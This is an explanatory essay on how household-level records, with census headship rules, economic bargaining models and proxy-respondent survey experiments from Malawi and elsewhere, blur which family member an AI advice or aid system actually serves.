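# Household data and the people an AI system serves

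## One household record, several people

Governments, aid agencies and farm-advice services often keep one record for each household. In surveys, a household is a group of people whom officials record together, usually because they share a home and meals. Agencies now use AI systems on these records to score families for cash aid or send advice about crops. Each system has a data unit, which is what one record represents, whether a person, a household, a plot, an account or a phone number. But individuals ask the questions, act on the answers and live with the results, and they may disagree. A unit mismatch occurs when the data unit is not the person who uses the system, makes the decisions or feels the effects, which makes it unclear whom the system serves.

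Social registries are databases that governments use to find people who qualify for public programmes. The World Bank (2025) estimates that the registries it has supported since 2001 reach around 713 million people in 34 countries. Brazil's registry, the Cadastro Único, connects 94.5 million people to more than 60 federal programmes. Such registries hold data on both individuals and households, so the important question is whether a system scores, pays or writes to the individual or the household.

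### An invented farm family

In an invented case, a ministry of agriculture runs an automated advice service from a register with one entry per farm. One entry is in a husband's name because he holds the title to the land. He was the one at home when an enumerator came some years ago, and he answered for everybody, including on a maize plot he seldom visits. His wife manages that plot, choosing the seed and deciding when to plant and weed. The phone number in the entry belongs to their eldest son, who is seventeen and takes the phone to town on weekdays. Most of the maize is stored to feed the family, including the younger children.

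That single entry merges six roles.

| Role | Meaning | In this family |
|---|---|---|
| Registered person | The person whose name stands on the record | The husband |
| Survey respondent | The person who answered the questions behind the record | The husband, for his wife as well as himself |
| Decision maker | The person or persons whose choice settles a given matter | The wife, for the maize plot |
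| User | The person who puts questions to the system or receives its messages | The son |
| Principal | A person whose goals and instructions the system should act on | Unclear |
| Beneficiary | A person whose welfare the system should improve, whether or not that person uses it | The children, among others |

Who decides in a household depends on the matter. The wife may decide about maize, the husband about cattle, and the couple together about school fees. Replacing the husband's name with the wife's would then correct the record for maize but make it wrong for cattle.

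### Why agencies count by household

The United Nations' *Principles and Recommendations for Population and Housing Censuses* (2025), the international standard for census-taking, defines a multi-person household as a group of people who live together and jointly provide themselves with food and other essentials. The members need not be relatives. They "may pool their resources" and share a budget, but meeting the definition does not mean that they do.

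Some countries use a simpler rule and treat everyone in one housing unit as one household. Countries that build their census from administrative registers mostly do this, since it is hard to tell from a register who shares housekeeping. Two families with separate kitchens at one address are two households under the housekeeping rule and one under the dwelling rule. A background paper for the UN Statistical Commission's *Harmonizing the estimation of total number of households* (2025) calls the definition "both complex and flexible" and warns that respondents and enumerators in different countries may read it differently.

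There are good reasons to collect data this way. Under the United Nations standard, the person remains the primary unit of a population census, and enumerators reach people through their households. One visit to an address yields details on everyone who lives there, and identifying households carefully makes fieldwork more efficient and improves coverage. Some facts, such as rent, tenure and television ownership, also describe the household as a whole, so recording them separately for each member would only repeat them.

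Welfare agencies have their own reasons for treating the household as a unit. Two people who cook together need less than twice the fuel of one, so an agency can hardly judge one member's needs without knowing about the others. One payment to one account also costs less to deliver and check than five separate payments. Agencies use the individual instead when the purpose calls for it, as they usually do for child allowances and social pensions.

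### How one member becomes the head

The head of household is the person a survey or register names as the household's reference person, often by custom the eldest man. Field manuals tend to let the family choose. Nutrition International, a development organisation, defines the head in its survey manual as the resident member whom the others acknowledge as head. The manual also defines a household partly by its members acknowledging the same head, so a family that disagrees about who the head is does not quite fit the definition.

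Other offices use mechanical rules. The British Government Statistical Service's *Household reference person harmonised standard* (2020) defines the reference person as the member who owns or rents the home. Among joint owners or tenants, the reference person is the one with the higher income, or the older one if their incomes are equal. The census of England and Wales instead ranks people by economic activity, with full-time workers ahead of part-time workers and the retired near the bottom. It breaks ties by age, then by the order of names on the form.

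The United Nations guidance starts from the purpose of the question, which is to sort people into families. It advises against automatically choosing the oldest person or the highest earner as the reference person, because someone from the middle generation has more relationships that a form can name exactly (a parent, a spouse, a child). Either spouse can be the reference person, and where two people head the household jointly, the office should enter either one.

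Suppose the husband's elderly father also lived on the invented farm. Custom might make him the head, the rule about title would pick the husband, and the UN guidance would accept the husband or the wife. None of these rules depends on who runs the maize plot. That suits a census, which uses the reference person to work out how the household's members are related, but it is a defect when a farm service treats the same field in the record as the farmer's name.

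The choice of reference person can matter even within statistics. The Population Reference Bureau's *What Is a Household?* describes an unmarried couple with a child related to only one of them. The U.S. census counts them as a single-parent family or as a nonfamily household, depending on which partner is the reference person.

### The argument over "head of household"

*Women's Work and Women's Households* (Folbre and Abel, 1989) recounts that in the 1790 American census, enumerators recorded only the name of the "head of the family". By 1850 the census office had extended the term to institutions, so a jailer counted as the head of a family made up of the inmates. From 1880, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Examining American Household Composition*, the census asked how each person in a household was related to its head.

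Folbre and Abel quote the 1950 census rule that a married woman could not be the head of a household if her husband lived with her. If a family named the wife as head, census staff edited the record to show the husband. Officials explained that such cases were few, that the husband was almost always an invalid, and that the edit avoided the need for a separate category. The Population Reference Bureau notes that the 1960 and 1970 forms offered "Wife of Head" as an answer but not "Husband of Head".

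This kind of editing can mislead anyone who later builds a model on the data. An analyst who looked for couples headed by the wife in the published tables of 1950 would find none, and could easily mistake a clerical rule for a fact about American marriage. A learning system trained on such records would make the same error, and the data would contain nothing to reveal it.

In 1976, Social Scientists in Population Research circulated a critique of the term "head of household", arguing that it suggested who "rules the roost" but had "no objective validity". Presser's (1998) history of the campaign, *Decapitating the U.S. Census Bureau's "Head of Household"*, describes the central complaint, which was that the label implied an authority structure the Bureau had assumed but never measured. Many people also found the term offensive. Pilot surveys found considerable dissatisfaction among respondents,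 according to Folbre and Abel, and the Bureau dropped the term from 1980. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Subject Definitions* attributes the change to adults sharing household responsibilities more, which made "head" increasingly inappropriate. The replacement, "householder", means a person in whose name the home is owned or rented, and if a couple own or rent jointly, it can be either spouse.

British statisticians made a similar change in 2001. The United Nations now says that many countries no longer consider the concept of a household head appropriate, though it still lets them use the word if they do so only to establish relationships. It also warns that enumerators and respondents often assume no woman can head a household that includes an adult man. The reforms dropped the claim that one member has authority over the household, but kept the practice of describing everyone else by their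 relation to one named person.

### What "aligned to someone" means

An AI system is aligned to a person, in the ordinary sense, when it reliably acts on that person's goals and instructions as the person means them. This definition assumes that the system or its builder can identify that person.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It finds that such assistants often remain organised around one primary user, which it calls the single-user assumption. It defines a principal as a user whose objectives, instructions, authority or resources the assistant should represent or act upon. Non-users never operate the assistant, but its information or actions still reach them. On these definitions the wife on the invented farm is a non-user, because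 her son does the typing, so she cannot be a principal. Yet the plot is hers to manage, and the question may well be hers too. A household service needs the broader definition in the table above, under which a principal need not be a user.

Suppose that on Monday the wife has her son ask whether to sell the spare maize now or store it. She wants grain in the house until the next harvest. On Thursday the husband borrows the phone and asks the same question in the same words, because he wants cash to pay off a loan. Both times, the service receives the same phone number, farm record and question. If its reply depends only on what it receives, it must treat the two alike, and if storing suits her aims and selling suits his, one of them gets advice that works against what they want. Better agronomy would not help, because the service doesn't know who is asking. It could ask, but the answer would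 not settle whose aims should count for maize that she grew on land that he owns.

Learning from feedback can make this worse. If the service adjusts to ratings from that phone, it combines several people's reactions into one profile, weighted by how often each person has the phone. That profile may not match the preferences of anyone in the house. Chen and colleagues note a related problem in how developers train the underlying models. The usual methods combine people's feedback into a single objective and do not represent several people with different aims.

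### Three errors

A unit mismatch can do harm in three ways, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different remedies.

The facts in a household record can describe someone other than the person they stand for. The service may fit its advice to a husband's schooling and irrigated field when the advice needs to reach his wife, who has a rain-fed plot. *Moving from the Household to the Individual* (Vijaya, Lahoti and Swaminathan, 2013) measured a similar problem in poverty figures, using a 2010 survey of 4,088 households in the Indian state of Karnataka. It classified adults as poor or not by their household's condition and, separately, by their own. The gap between women's and men's poverty rates was 1 percentage point by the household measure and 39 points by the individual measure, which also counted a majority of the people in "non-poor" households as poor.

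The change in data unit may not account for all of the 39 points, because some indicators also change. Both measures cover education, living standards, productive assets and empowerment, but the individual version looks at personal ownership and freedom to travel, where women would be expected to fare worse. However, the survey had no data on health, and Vijaya and colleagues think the true gap is probably larger for that reason.

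A system can send correct information to someone in the household who cannot act on it. For example, a warning about armyworm in the maize might reach the son in town on a Tuesday, while his mother doesn't hear of it until Saturday, or at all.

**The wrong person benefited.** The wife receives the advice and follows it. The yield rises, but her husband sells the surplus to pay his loan. If the ministry meant to improve the children's diet, it has failed, although its records would show a larger harvest and make the advice look like a success.

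Any of these can occur without the others. A record can have the correct phone number and still describe the wrong plot, and even if the record of the wife is accurate, someone else may get the money from her maize.

### When one record is good enough

Defenders of the household record can answer that most families are not so divided. If members share their resources, it matters little who receives a transfer or sells a crop, because everyone gains. If they share information, the son passes on the warning the same evening, and any adult can answer an enumerator accurately for the rest. If they share aims, the husband and wife want the same advice about the maize, so the service does not need to know which of them is asking. Economists have a similar standard model, the unitary model, which treats the household as one decision maker with one budget.

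The argument is fairly strong. Many couples do eat from one pot, talk every day and want the same things for their children. For some goods the merged record is correct. Vijaya and colleagues, who argue for individual measurement, still give every member of a household the same score for having a toilet, since all of them can use it and nobody can say whose it is. Separate interviews also take longer, and questions about who controls what may start quarrels that the agency will not be there to settle.

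The defence holds only as far as the three kinds of sharing occur, and a family may have one without the others. A couple can share every meal but keep their debts secret from each other, or tell each other everything but disagree about whether to sell the maize.

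## Economic models of how a household decides

Economists have modelled couples who share everything, couples who bargain and couples who keep their money separate. These models all describe a person's aims with a utility function, a formula that gives a higher number to outcomes the person prefers. Below, H stands for the husband's utility and W for the wife's.

Standard consumer theory describes one person choosing within one budget, but much of the data on spending covers whole households. In 1956 the economist Paul Samuelson asked when a household could be treated as one person. *Household Models* (Apps and Rees, 2007), a history of the field, restates his answer. If the members agree on how to weigh each other's well-being, and will move any amount of money among themselves to get the best result by that weighting, their combined purchases look exactly like those of a single consumer.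 The members may still have different tastes, but the household's combined purchases would not show this.

### The altruistic head

Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, also arrived at one utility function for the whole family, but took it from one member. In the two-person case, the husband chooses h and w to

maximise H(h, w), subject to h + w = I₁ + I₂.

Here h is the husband's consumption, w is the wife's, I₁ is his income and I₂ is hers, and one unit of consumption costs one unit of money. His utility rises with her consumption as well as his own, because he cares about her. He gives her money until one more unit of consumption would raise his utility equally whether she or he consumed it.

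Suppose a husband earns 70, his wife earns 30, and he prefers an equal split. He gives her 20 and each consumes 50. If the government then takes 10 from him and pays it to her, he gives her 10 instead of 20, and each still consumes 50. Economists call this prediction income pooling, and *Bargaining and Distribution in Marriage* (Lundberg and Pollak, 1996) reports that evidence from real couples goes against it.

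The "head" in Becker's model is whichever member cares enough about all the others to give them money, who may not be the person a register names as head. The other members can be selfish. Suppose the son on the invented farm cares only about himself and could do a job that costs him 10 and adds 15 to his mother's income. The family would be 5 richer, and a father who wants everyone to share the gain would adjust his gifts until the son came out ahead, so the son does the job. Becker called this the "rotten kid" theorem. He also argued that even with dictatorial power, the head would choose the same division he reaches through gifts.

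If Becker is right about a family, the head's preferences describe it fully, and a system that knew them would need nothing more. But the result fails if the head wants to take money rather than give it. If the husband is the head and earns 40 while his wife earns 60, he would want 10 from her, which he could not get by making gifts. He must also be willing to give money for any purpose. If he cares only about particular things she buys, and his earmarked gifts exceed what she would have spent on them, it matters again who has the income. Some families have no head, because everyone is too selfish to give or, in another case Becker describes, because everyone wants to give and nobody will accept.

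If a household behaves like one consumer, a rise in the husband's wage should also change the wife's working hours by as much as an equal rise in her wage changes his, once the analyst has removed the effect of the change in income. Published studies generally reject this prediction. Apps and Rees think those studies are flawed because they count all time outside paid work as leisure, ignoring cooking and child care, but doubt that a better test would support the prediction.

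### Bargaining with an outside option

Manser and Brown (1980), in *Marriage and household decision-making*, and McElroy and Horney (1981), in *Nash-Bargained Household Decisions*, gave each spouse a separate utility function and treated the household's choice as a bargain. Both used a solution devised by the mathematician John Nash, in which the couple pick the affordable plan that maximises

(H − H₀) × (W − W₀).

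H₀ is the utility the husband could expect outside this household, and W₀ is the wife's. Economists call these outside options or threat points. Each bracket is one spouse's gain from the marriage. Because the formula multiplies the gains, a plan that gives either spouse no gain scores zero.

Suppose utility equals money and the couple has 100 to divide. Alone, he would have 40 and she would have 20. Living together gives them a surplus of 40, and the product of their gains is largest when they split it equally, so he gets 60 and she gets 40. If a factory then opens nearby and a job there would give her 30 on her own, the division moves to 55 for him and 45 for her, even though she has not taken the job and may never have mentioned it. In this model both spouses decide, and each one's bargaining power depends on how well off they would be alone.

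Apps and Rees explain that the two papers had different purposes. Manser and Brown wanted to explain why people marry, so in their model each partner's outside option is the next best prospect on the marriage market, and the surplus comes from shared goods and affection. McElroy and Horney wanted to know how an existing household's purchases would differ from one person's.

Apps and Rees also recount an objection that Lundberg and Pollak raised in 1993. Suppose the state pays a benefit to the husband during marriage but would pay it to the wife after a divorce, and a reform then pays it to her during marriage too. The reform changes neither the couple's total income nor what each would have after divorcing, so the formula predicts no change. Lundberg and Pollak thought the wife would gain influence, and they also doubted that couples settle everyday disagreements by threatening divorce.

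Their "separate spheres" model keeps the product but replaces the outside options with life in an uncooperative marriage:

(H − H₁) × (W − W₁).

H₁ and W₁ are the utilities the spouses would have if they stayed together but stopped planning jointly. Each would then use their own income to pay only for the things that custom assigns to them. If he pays for the house and she pays for food, he chooses how much to spend on the house while taking her spending on food as given, and she does the reverse. Money paid to the wife changes what she could buy if they stopped planning jointly, so it changes the bargain even if they never stop.

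Apps and Rees find the role of custom too strong. A husband who thinks there is too little food can buy some himself, and once both spouses buy both goods, the prediction fails. They prefer Konrad and Lommerud's 1995 version, in which husbands and wives specialise because each is better at producing different things at home.

### The collective model

Pierre-André Chiappori's collective model, from papers of 1988 and 1992, leaves open how the couple bargain. It assumes only that they waste nothing: no other use of their resources would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. Economists call such an outcome Pareto efficient. The couple act as if they

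maximise μH + (1 − μ)W

within their joint budget. The Greek letter μ is the husband's bargaining weight, a number from 0 to 1 for how much his preferences count, and 1 − μ is the wife's. If μ is 1, he decides alone. At 0.5 the two utilities count equally. Nash's solution is also Pareto efficient, so it fits inside this model as one account of where μ comes from.

In *Decision-Making in Complex Households*, Rangel and Thomas (2020) let the weight vary with prices, the household's total resources and "distribution factors", which are facts that affect a member's power in the household, such as the wife's ownership of land. Other examples in the literature are divorce law and the ratio of men to women of marriageable age. If none of these changed the weight, the couple would again look like Samuelson's fictitious consumer.

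The two camps argued over how much economists could learn from each model. Chiappori had written that Nash bargaining had "weak empirical relevance". McElroy and Horney (1990), in a reply also titled *Nash-Bargained Household Decisions*, called this incorrect because their model ties the division inside a family to opportunities outside it, and so yields many more predictions than the assumption of efficiency alone. Chiappori's (1991) rejoinder discussed whether an economist could estimate such a model by observing the threat points independently. This is difficult in practice with household records, which seldom show what each spouse would have after a separation.

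### How tastes and power mix in the data

The farm couple can show what a weighted sum does to data. Suppose they have 100 to spend on two shared goods, repairs to the house (x) and schooling for the children (y), and that their utilities are

H = 0.8 ln x + 0.2 ln y and W = 0.2 ln x + 0.8 ln y.

The symbol ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each extra unit of a good worth less than the one before. A person with this kind of utility spends a share of the budget on each good equal to the number in front of that good's logarithm. So if each decided alone, the husband would spend 80 on repairs and the wife would spend 20.

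With a weight of 0.7 for the husband, the couple maximise 0.7H + 0.3W. The number in front of ln x becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so they spend 62 on repairs and 38 on schooling. In general, the share is

s = μa + (1 − μ)b,

where a is the husband's taste for repairs and b is the wife's. Many combinations of a, b and μ give the same s. A couple with tastes of 0.9 and 0.34 and equal weights also spend 62, as does one person with a taste of 0.62.

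| Household | Taste for repairs | Husband's weight | Spending on repairs | Spending after his weight falls by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The farm couple | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.7 | 62 | 44 |
| A second couple | 0.9 and 0.34 | 0.5 | 62 | 45 |
| One person | 0.62 | None | 62 | 62 |

A system that fits one set of preferences to the farm couple's purchases will estimate a share of 0.62. This number combines what each of them wants with how much each gets their way, and it does not match the taste of anyone in the house. More data of the same kind will not separate preferences from power. In this example the share does not depend on prices or income, so another ten years of receipts would still give 0.62 if the bargaining weight held steady. With other utility functions, price changes can reveal more, but an analyst still has to observe something that shifts power between the couple.

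The system will predict well until bargaining power shifts between the spouses. If the wife inherits a field and the husband's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.4, repairs drop to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 of the budget, but the system still predicts 0.62. If it retrains on the new purchases, it will infer that the household now values schooling more, although neither spouse's preferences have changed.

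Good prediction also does not make 0.62 a good target for advice. If the system recommends spending 62 on repairs because the family "prefers" it, it adopts the husband's weight of 0.7 as well as the couple's tastes. The collective model describes that weight but does not justify it, and anyone who writes a weighted objective for an assistant with several users has to choose the weights.

### What would separate them

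Goods that only one member uses give some information about the weights. Apps and Rees note that if only one person consumes a good, such as their own leisure, the household's demand for it depends on that person's share of the money, not on the total. Suppose the husband also buys tobacco and the wife buys cloth for herself, and each cares as much about this private good as about the two shared goods together. Out of 100, the couple then spend 35 on tobacco, 15 on cloth, 31 on repairs and 19 on schooling. Their spending on tobacco and cloth is in the ratio 7 to 3, the same as their weights.

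This inference assumes that they care equally about their private goods. If he likes tobacco more than she likes cloth, the same purchases could come from a couple with more equal power. Knowing the weights is also not enough to work out the tastes. With μ at 0.7, tastes of 0.8 and 0.2 give a share of 0.62, but so do tastes of 0.74 and 0.34.

A change in outside options can settle it. After the wife inherits the field, tobacco falls to 20 and cloth rises to 30, which puts the weights at 0.4 and 0.6. The family now spends 22 of the 50 that goes to shared goods on repairs, a share of 0.44. The analyst has two equations,

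0.7a + 0.3b = 0.62 and 0.4a + 0.6b = 0.44,

and only a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 satisfy both. Without the figures for tobacco and cloth, the analyst would know only that the share fell by 0.18. That drop is the change in weight multiplied by the gap in tastes, so it could be 0.3 × 0.6 or 0.2 × 0.9. It would show that the spouses disagree, and who wants more repairs, but not by how much.

The change must also come from outside the household. Rangel and Thomas measure power by the land a person owns through a title or inheritance, because neighbours recognise such claims and the owner can expect to keep the land if the household breaks up. They don't count land that a person only manages, because the couple may have bargained over who manages it. By that standard, the maize plot on the invented farm would be a poor measure of the wife's power, because she runs it but her husband holds the title.

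### When each spouse decides alone

The models so far assume that the couple reach an agreement that wastes nothing. In a non-cooperative model they make no joint plan. Let g₁ be what the husband pays towards something shared, such as a new roof, and g₂ what the wife pays. He takes g₂ as given and chooses g₁ to

maximise H(I₁ − g₁, g₁ + g₂),

where I₁ − g₁ is what he has left for himself and g₁ + g₂ is the total spent on the roof. She does the same with her own income and utility. The outcome is a pair of payments that neither of them wants to change alone.

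In a simple example, two members of a household each have 50 to divide between private spending and a shared roof. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their private spending plus the logarithm of the total spent on the roof. If they decide separately, each pays about 17 toward the roof, for a total of about 33. If they agreed to pay 25 each, the roof would get 50 and both would be better off. They pay less when deciding separately because each bears the full cost of their own payment but counts only their half of the benefit.

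If 10 then moves from the wife to the husband, he pays 27 and she pays 7, so the roof still gets 33 and each still keeps 33. This couple would pass a test of income pooling even though they do not cooperate at all. Apps and Rees stress that passing does not show that the members share their money. The result holds only while both contribute. If he had 70 and she had 30, she would pay nothing, and a further transfer would change the outcome.

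Spouses live together for years and can repay each other's favours and slights, so many economists expect them to reach an efficient arrangement. Lundberg and Pollak, in *Efficiency in Marriage*, accept that argument when circumstances stay the same. But some decisions change how much power each spouse will have later, and spouses can seldom commit to not using that power. A wife might refuse a plan that would make the couple richer this year if it would leave her with less bargaining power next year.

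### Udry's test on farm plots

*Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household* (Udry 1995) directly tests whether households are efficient by comparing plots within the same household in Burkina Faso, where husbands, wives and grown sons farm separate plots. Suppose a husband and wife have identical plots of millet, but his gets far more labour and manure. Extra inputs add less and less to a harvest, so moving some from his plot to hers would raise the couple's total, and they could divide the gain so that both benefit. An efficient couple would therefore farm the two plots alike, whatever each wants to do with the crop.

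The data came from a survey of 150 households in six villages, which enumerators visited about every ten days. Udry used the 1981 to 1983 seasons, which cover 4,655 plots. The survey team counted people as one household if they worked a common field and ate from a common granary. In doubtful cases, the household head decided who belonged.

Udry estimated the equation

Q = βX + γG + λ + ε.

Q is the value of a plot's output per hectare. X contains the plot's size, soil, position on the slope and distance from home, and β measures their effects. G equals 1 if a woman controls the plot and 0 if a man does. The term λ is common to all plots with the same household, crop and year, so only those plots are compared with each other, and ε covers everything else. If households are efficient, γ, the coefficient on G, should be zero.

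Among comparable plots, those controlled by women yielded about 27,700 CFA francs less per hectare than those controlled by men, a gap of over 30 per cent of the average yield. Simple averages show the opposite, with about 105,000 francs per hectare on women's plots and 80,000 on men's, but they are misleading because women's plots were much smaller and carried different crops.

The gap arose because men's plots received far more of the men's labour, more of the children's, and almost all of the manure. Udry estimated that a household could raise its output of the affected crops by about 6 per cent by spreading the same labour and manure more evenly across its plots.

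He checked several other explanations. Women's plots looked no worse than men's on the traits he could measure. The gap remained on plots within 100 metres of the home, so walking time did not account for it, and he found no significant difference in farming technique between men and women. Yields also differed among men in the same family. Household heads' yields exceeded those of the other men, mostly their sons, by about 18 per cent of the average yield.

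The failure was limited, though. Redistributing inputs among households in the same village would have raised output by 13 per cent, about twice the gain available within a household, so families shared labour and manure better than neighbours did. In the Sahelian region, the poorest in the survey, Udry found no significant gap between men's and women's plots.

Udry suggests that a couple might forgo income from the wife's land because she might lose her claim to it if she kept letting her husband farm it. Lundberg and Pollak describe this kind of fear. Hiring him is hardly an option either, since the ethnographic studies Udry reviewed report husbands paying wives for farm work but no wives paying husbands.

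Rangel and Thomas dispute the conclusion. They used a 2014 survey of Burkina Faso and found the same gap between men's and women's plots. But when they ran the test on plots belonging to one person, the results implied that individual farmers also misallocate inputs among their own fields. Since a farmer has no reason to bargain with himself, they suspect that plots differ in ways that farmers know about and surveys don't record. One possible difference is fallowing, because women leave their plots to rest less often and the soil suffers.

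Rangel and Thomas also tested efficiency using the same families' purchases. In an efficient household, a distribution factor should affect purchases only through the bargaining weight. If more land for the wife raises spending on schooling by 6 and cuts tobacco by 3, then any other factor that raises schooling by 2 through her weight should cut tobacco by 1. The purchases fitted this pattern once Rangel and Thomas allowed for enough decision makers. However, passing such a test is weaker evidence of efficiency than it sounds, because *Engel Curves of Noncooperative Households* proves that when an analyst compares families only by income and distribution factors, any spending pattern that a non-cooperative couple could produce also fits a collective model. Rangel and Thomas also had price differences between markets, which gave their test more power.

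Udry's yield gap is therefore well supported, but his explanation is less certain. Nikiema and Bitibale (2024), in *Gender Gap in Agricultural Productivity and Differences in Crop Choice*, still describe the causes of such gaps as unresolved. The gap matters to a farm-advice service under either explanation. The service's advice may assume that a household will put manure wherever on the farm it adds most to the harvest. That advice could fail because the husband keeps the manure for his own field or because the wife's soil needs something else, and a record for the farm as a whole would not show either problem.

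Rangel and Thomas defend the view that households decide efficiently, but not the view that they have a single decision maker. Their results are consistent with two decision makers in households headed by a monogamous couple with no grown sons at home, and up to three in larger households, including those where a man has several wives.

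## Survey experiments on who answers for the household

Tests of how couples make decisions depend on survey data, and in most household surveys one member, called a proxy respondent, answers for the rest. *Whom to ask?* (Fiala and Masselus, 2022) describes the usual choice as the "most knowledgeable" member, who is often the household head. Interviewing one person costs less than interviewing everyone and leaves fewer gaps in the data. Survey offices also often assume that husbands and wives know each other's affairs.

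Kilic, Moylan and Koolwal (2021), in *Getting the (Gender-Disaggregated) Lay of the Land*, describe how Malawi's Fourth Integrated Household Survey of 2016–17 chose who answered questions about land. The enumerator listed every parcel that the household owned or farmed, then asked to interview the member who knew most about each one. If that person was away while the team was in the area, someone else answered. In 90 per cent of households with several parcels, the same person answered for all of them. Of the men who answered, 96 per cent were household heads, compared with 49 per cent of the women.

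The enumerator asked who in the household owned the parcel, and the respondent could name up to four members. Analysts then count the named members as owners and everyone else as non-owners, so a woman who was at the market that day has a complete entry in the data even though she answered no questions.

### Land in two Malawi surveys

Malawi's National Statistical Office ran the Integrated Household Panel Survey of 2016 alongside the standard survey. Its enumerators tried to interview up to four adults in each home privately, at the same time if possible, with women interviewing women and men interviewing men. They asked each adult whether he or she was among the owners of each parcel. The standard survey covered 12,480 households, and the panel survey covered 2,508.

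The table gives the percentage of adults in farming who solely owned at least one parcel, and the percentage who alone would decide how to use the money from selling or renting out a parcel.

| Group | Sole owner, standard survey | Sole owner, private interviews | Sole say over money, standard survey | Sole say over money, private interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 27 | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| All women | 37 | 33 | 20 | 18 |
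| Women who head a household | 80 | 63 | 37 | 44 |
| Other women | 22 | 24 | 14 | 11 |

Women's ownership is unusually high in Malawi because more than half of households follow matrilineal custom, in which land passes through the female line. But the interview method reverses the comparison between men and women who are not household heads. These women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to be sole owners in the standard survey, but 6 points more likely in the private interviews.

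The statistical office did not assign households to the two methods at random, and the samples differ. Household heads made up 73 per cent of the men in the standard survey but 65 per cent in the private one, which matters because men who own land are nearly always heads. The samples differ partly because enumerators failed to interview 24 per cent of the men and 12 per cent of the women they wanted to see privately. After adjusting for headship, age, schooling and other traits, Kilic and colleagues still found that men's sole ownership was about 9 percentage points higher under the standard method. Women's sole ownership no longer differed clearly between the methods, but their joint ownership was 3 points lower under the standard one.

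Proxy respondents cannot explain every difference in the table. The largest change is among women who head a household, and 95 per cent of them had answered for themselves in the standard survey too. The wording may have mattered more for them. A widow may name herself when asked who in the household owns a parcel, because nobody else at home has a better claim. She may still say no when asked directly whether she is an owner, because she thinks of the land as her family's. The two surveys differed in both respondents and questions, so comparing them cannot fully separate the two effects.

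### Work in the same surveys

Kilic, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2022), in *Are You Being Asked?*, used the same pair of surveys to study employment. Both surveys used the same wording for the questions about work, so this comparison avoids the main doubt about the land figures. In the standard survey, proxies answered for 40 per cent of people aged 18 to 64.

After adjustment for differences between the samples, the share of women reported to have tended livestock in the past week was 2.6 percentage points lower under the standard method than in the private interviews, a relative drop of 15 per cent. The share of women reported to run a business outside farming was 3.6 points lower, a relative drop of about 45 per cent. Before adjustment, 12 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women ran such a business according to the standard survey, compared with 14 and 13 per cent in the private interviews.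 The standard method therefore made men look much more likely than women to run a business, while the private interviews showed almost no difference.

Some of men's work was missing too. Over a twelve-month period, the share of men with a paid job was 3.1 percentage points lower in the standard survey. Reported crop work did not differ clearly for either sex. This may be because relatives can easily see who goes to the fields but can overlook a small trade in snacks or soap.

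Proxy answers contributed more to the shortfall than answers people gave for themselves. However, the private survey also used enumerators of the same sex as the respondent and gave people more time, so proxy answers may not explain the whole shortfall.

Randomised experiments give more mixed results. Kilic and colleagues describe one with 1,344 households in Tanzania, in which using a proxy lowered the number of men recorded as working in agriculture but made no difference for women. The effect was weaker when the proxy was the man's wife or had some schooling. Proxies also made no difference to figures on child labour in that experiment. But among 1,200 coffee-growing households in Ethiopia, adults reported less work by girls than the girls did. Proxies do not always undercount women, so an analyst cannot correct the data by raising every woman's figure by a fixed amount.

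### When husband and wife give different answers

Kilic and colleagues also used the private interviews in Malawi to compare the answers of 931 couples about 1,719 parcels. Husband and wife agreed about ownership on 71 per cent of the parcels, and about who would control the money from a sale or rental on 58 per cent. Without the many parcels that both spouses said they had no claim to, agreement falls to about 61 per cent on ownership and 39 per cent on money.

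Both spouses claimed to be the sole owner on only 1.5 per cent of parcels. More often, one spouse called the land joint and the other claimed no share in it, which happened on 17 per cent of parcels. Spouses disagreed in the same way about control of the money on 38 per cent. The economist Markus Goldstein points out in the World Bank's *Property rights?* that an enumerator who spoke only to the spouse who claimed no share would miss the other's claim.

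Agreement also varies widely between countries. Couples agreed about ownership on around 95 per cent of parcels in Cambodia, 90 per cent in Ethiopia and 75 per cent in Tanzania, but on only 45 per cent in an earlier experiment in Uganda.

Researchers have found similar disagreements about who makes farm decisions. For *Husband and Wife Perspectives on Farm Household Decision-making Authority*, Anderson, Reynolds and Gugerty (2017) interviewed husbands and wives separately in 1,851 Tanzanian households about 13 household and farming decisions. How much authority the wife appeared to have depended on which spouse they asked. *He Says, She Says* (Ambler, Doss and colleagues, 2021) compared Bangladeshi spouses' answers about whether the wife owned assets and took part in decisions, and found the disagreement "substantial and systematic".

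In the highlands of Ecuador, pesticide use is widespread and training programmes need to reach whoever decides about it. Alwang, Larochelle and Barrera (2017), in *Farm decision making and gender*, randomly assigned farm households there to an interview with a man, a woman, or both separately. They concluded that one respondent may be enough for qualitative information, but that measuring men's and women's roles precisely may take more complex methods.

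### Why spouses disagree

Sometimes one spouse is mistaken. A husband may have forgotten, or never known, how much his wife earned from selling eggs. Spouses may also understand a question differently. Kilic and colleagues cite research in South Africa and Uganda in which men and women interpreted "joint" ownership in different ways.

Spouses may also disagree because one is hiding something from the other. Ambler, Doss and colleagues, in *Making sense of why spouses disagree in household surveys*, argue that the disagreement in Bangladesh points to assets wives own, or decisions they make, without their husbands' knowledge. When Fiala and Masselus asked people directly, 12 per cent of respondents in Uganda and 7 per cent in Paraguay said they hid income from their spouse, while 16 and 8 per cent suspected their spouse of doing so.

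A husband and wife who disagree about who owns their land may both be answering honestly. Hardly any farmland in Malawi has a title document, so ownership depends largely on custom and on what other people accept, which spouses can judge differently. Kilic and colleagues found that disagreements in which the wife claimed at least some ownership were more common when she was the main decision maker over crops or had married under matrilineal custom. This pattern would be unlikely if the wives' extra claims were only slips of memory.

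These causes need different responses. Clearer questions can reduce mistakes. If a wife is hiding savings, a service that combines both spouses' answers and shows the couple the result could harm her. If spouses honestly disagree about who owns a piece of land, better measurement will not produce a single correct entry.

### When the errors cancel out

Spouses can disagree about many details and still give similar household totals. Fiala and Masselus tested this with about 4,100 couples in rural Uganda and Paraguay in which one spouse had applied for a small loan. They randomly chose whether enumerators asked the applicant alone, both spouses together or, in Uganda only, each spouse separately about household income.

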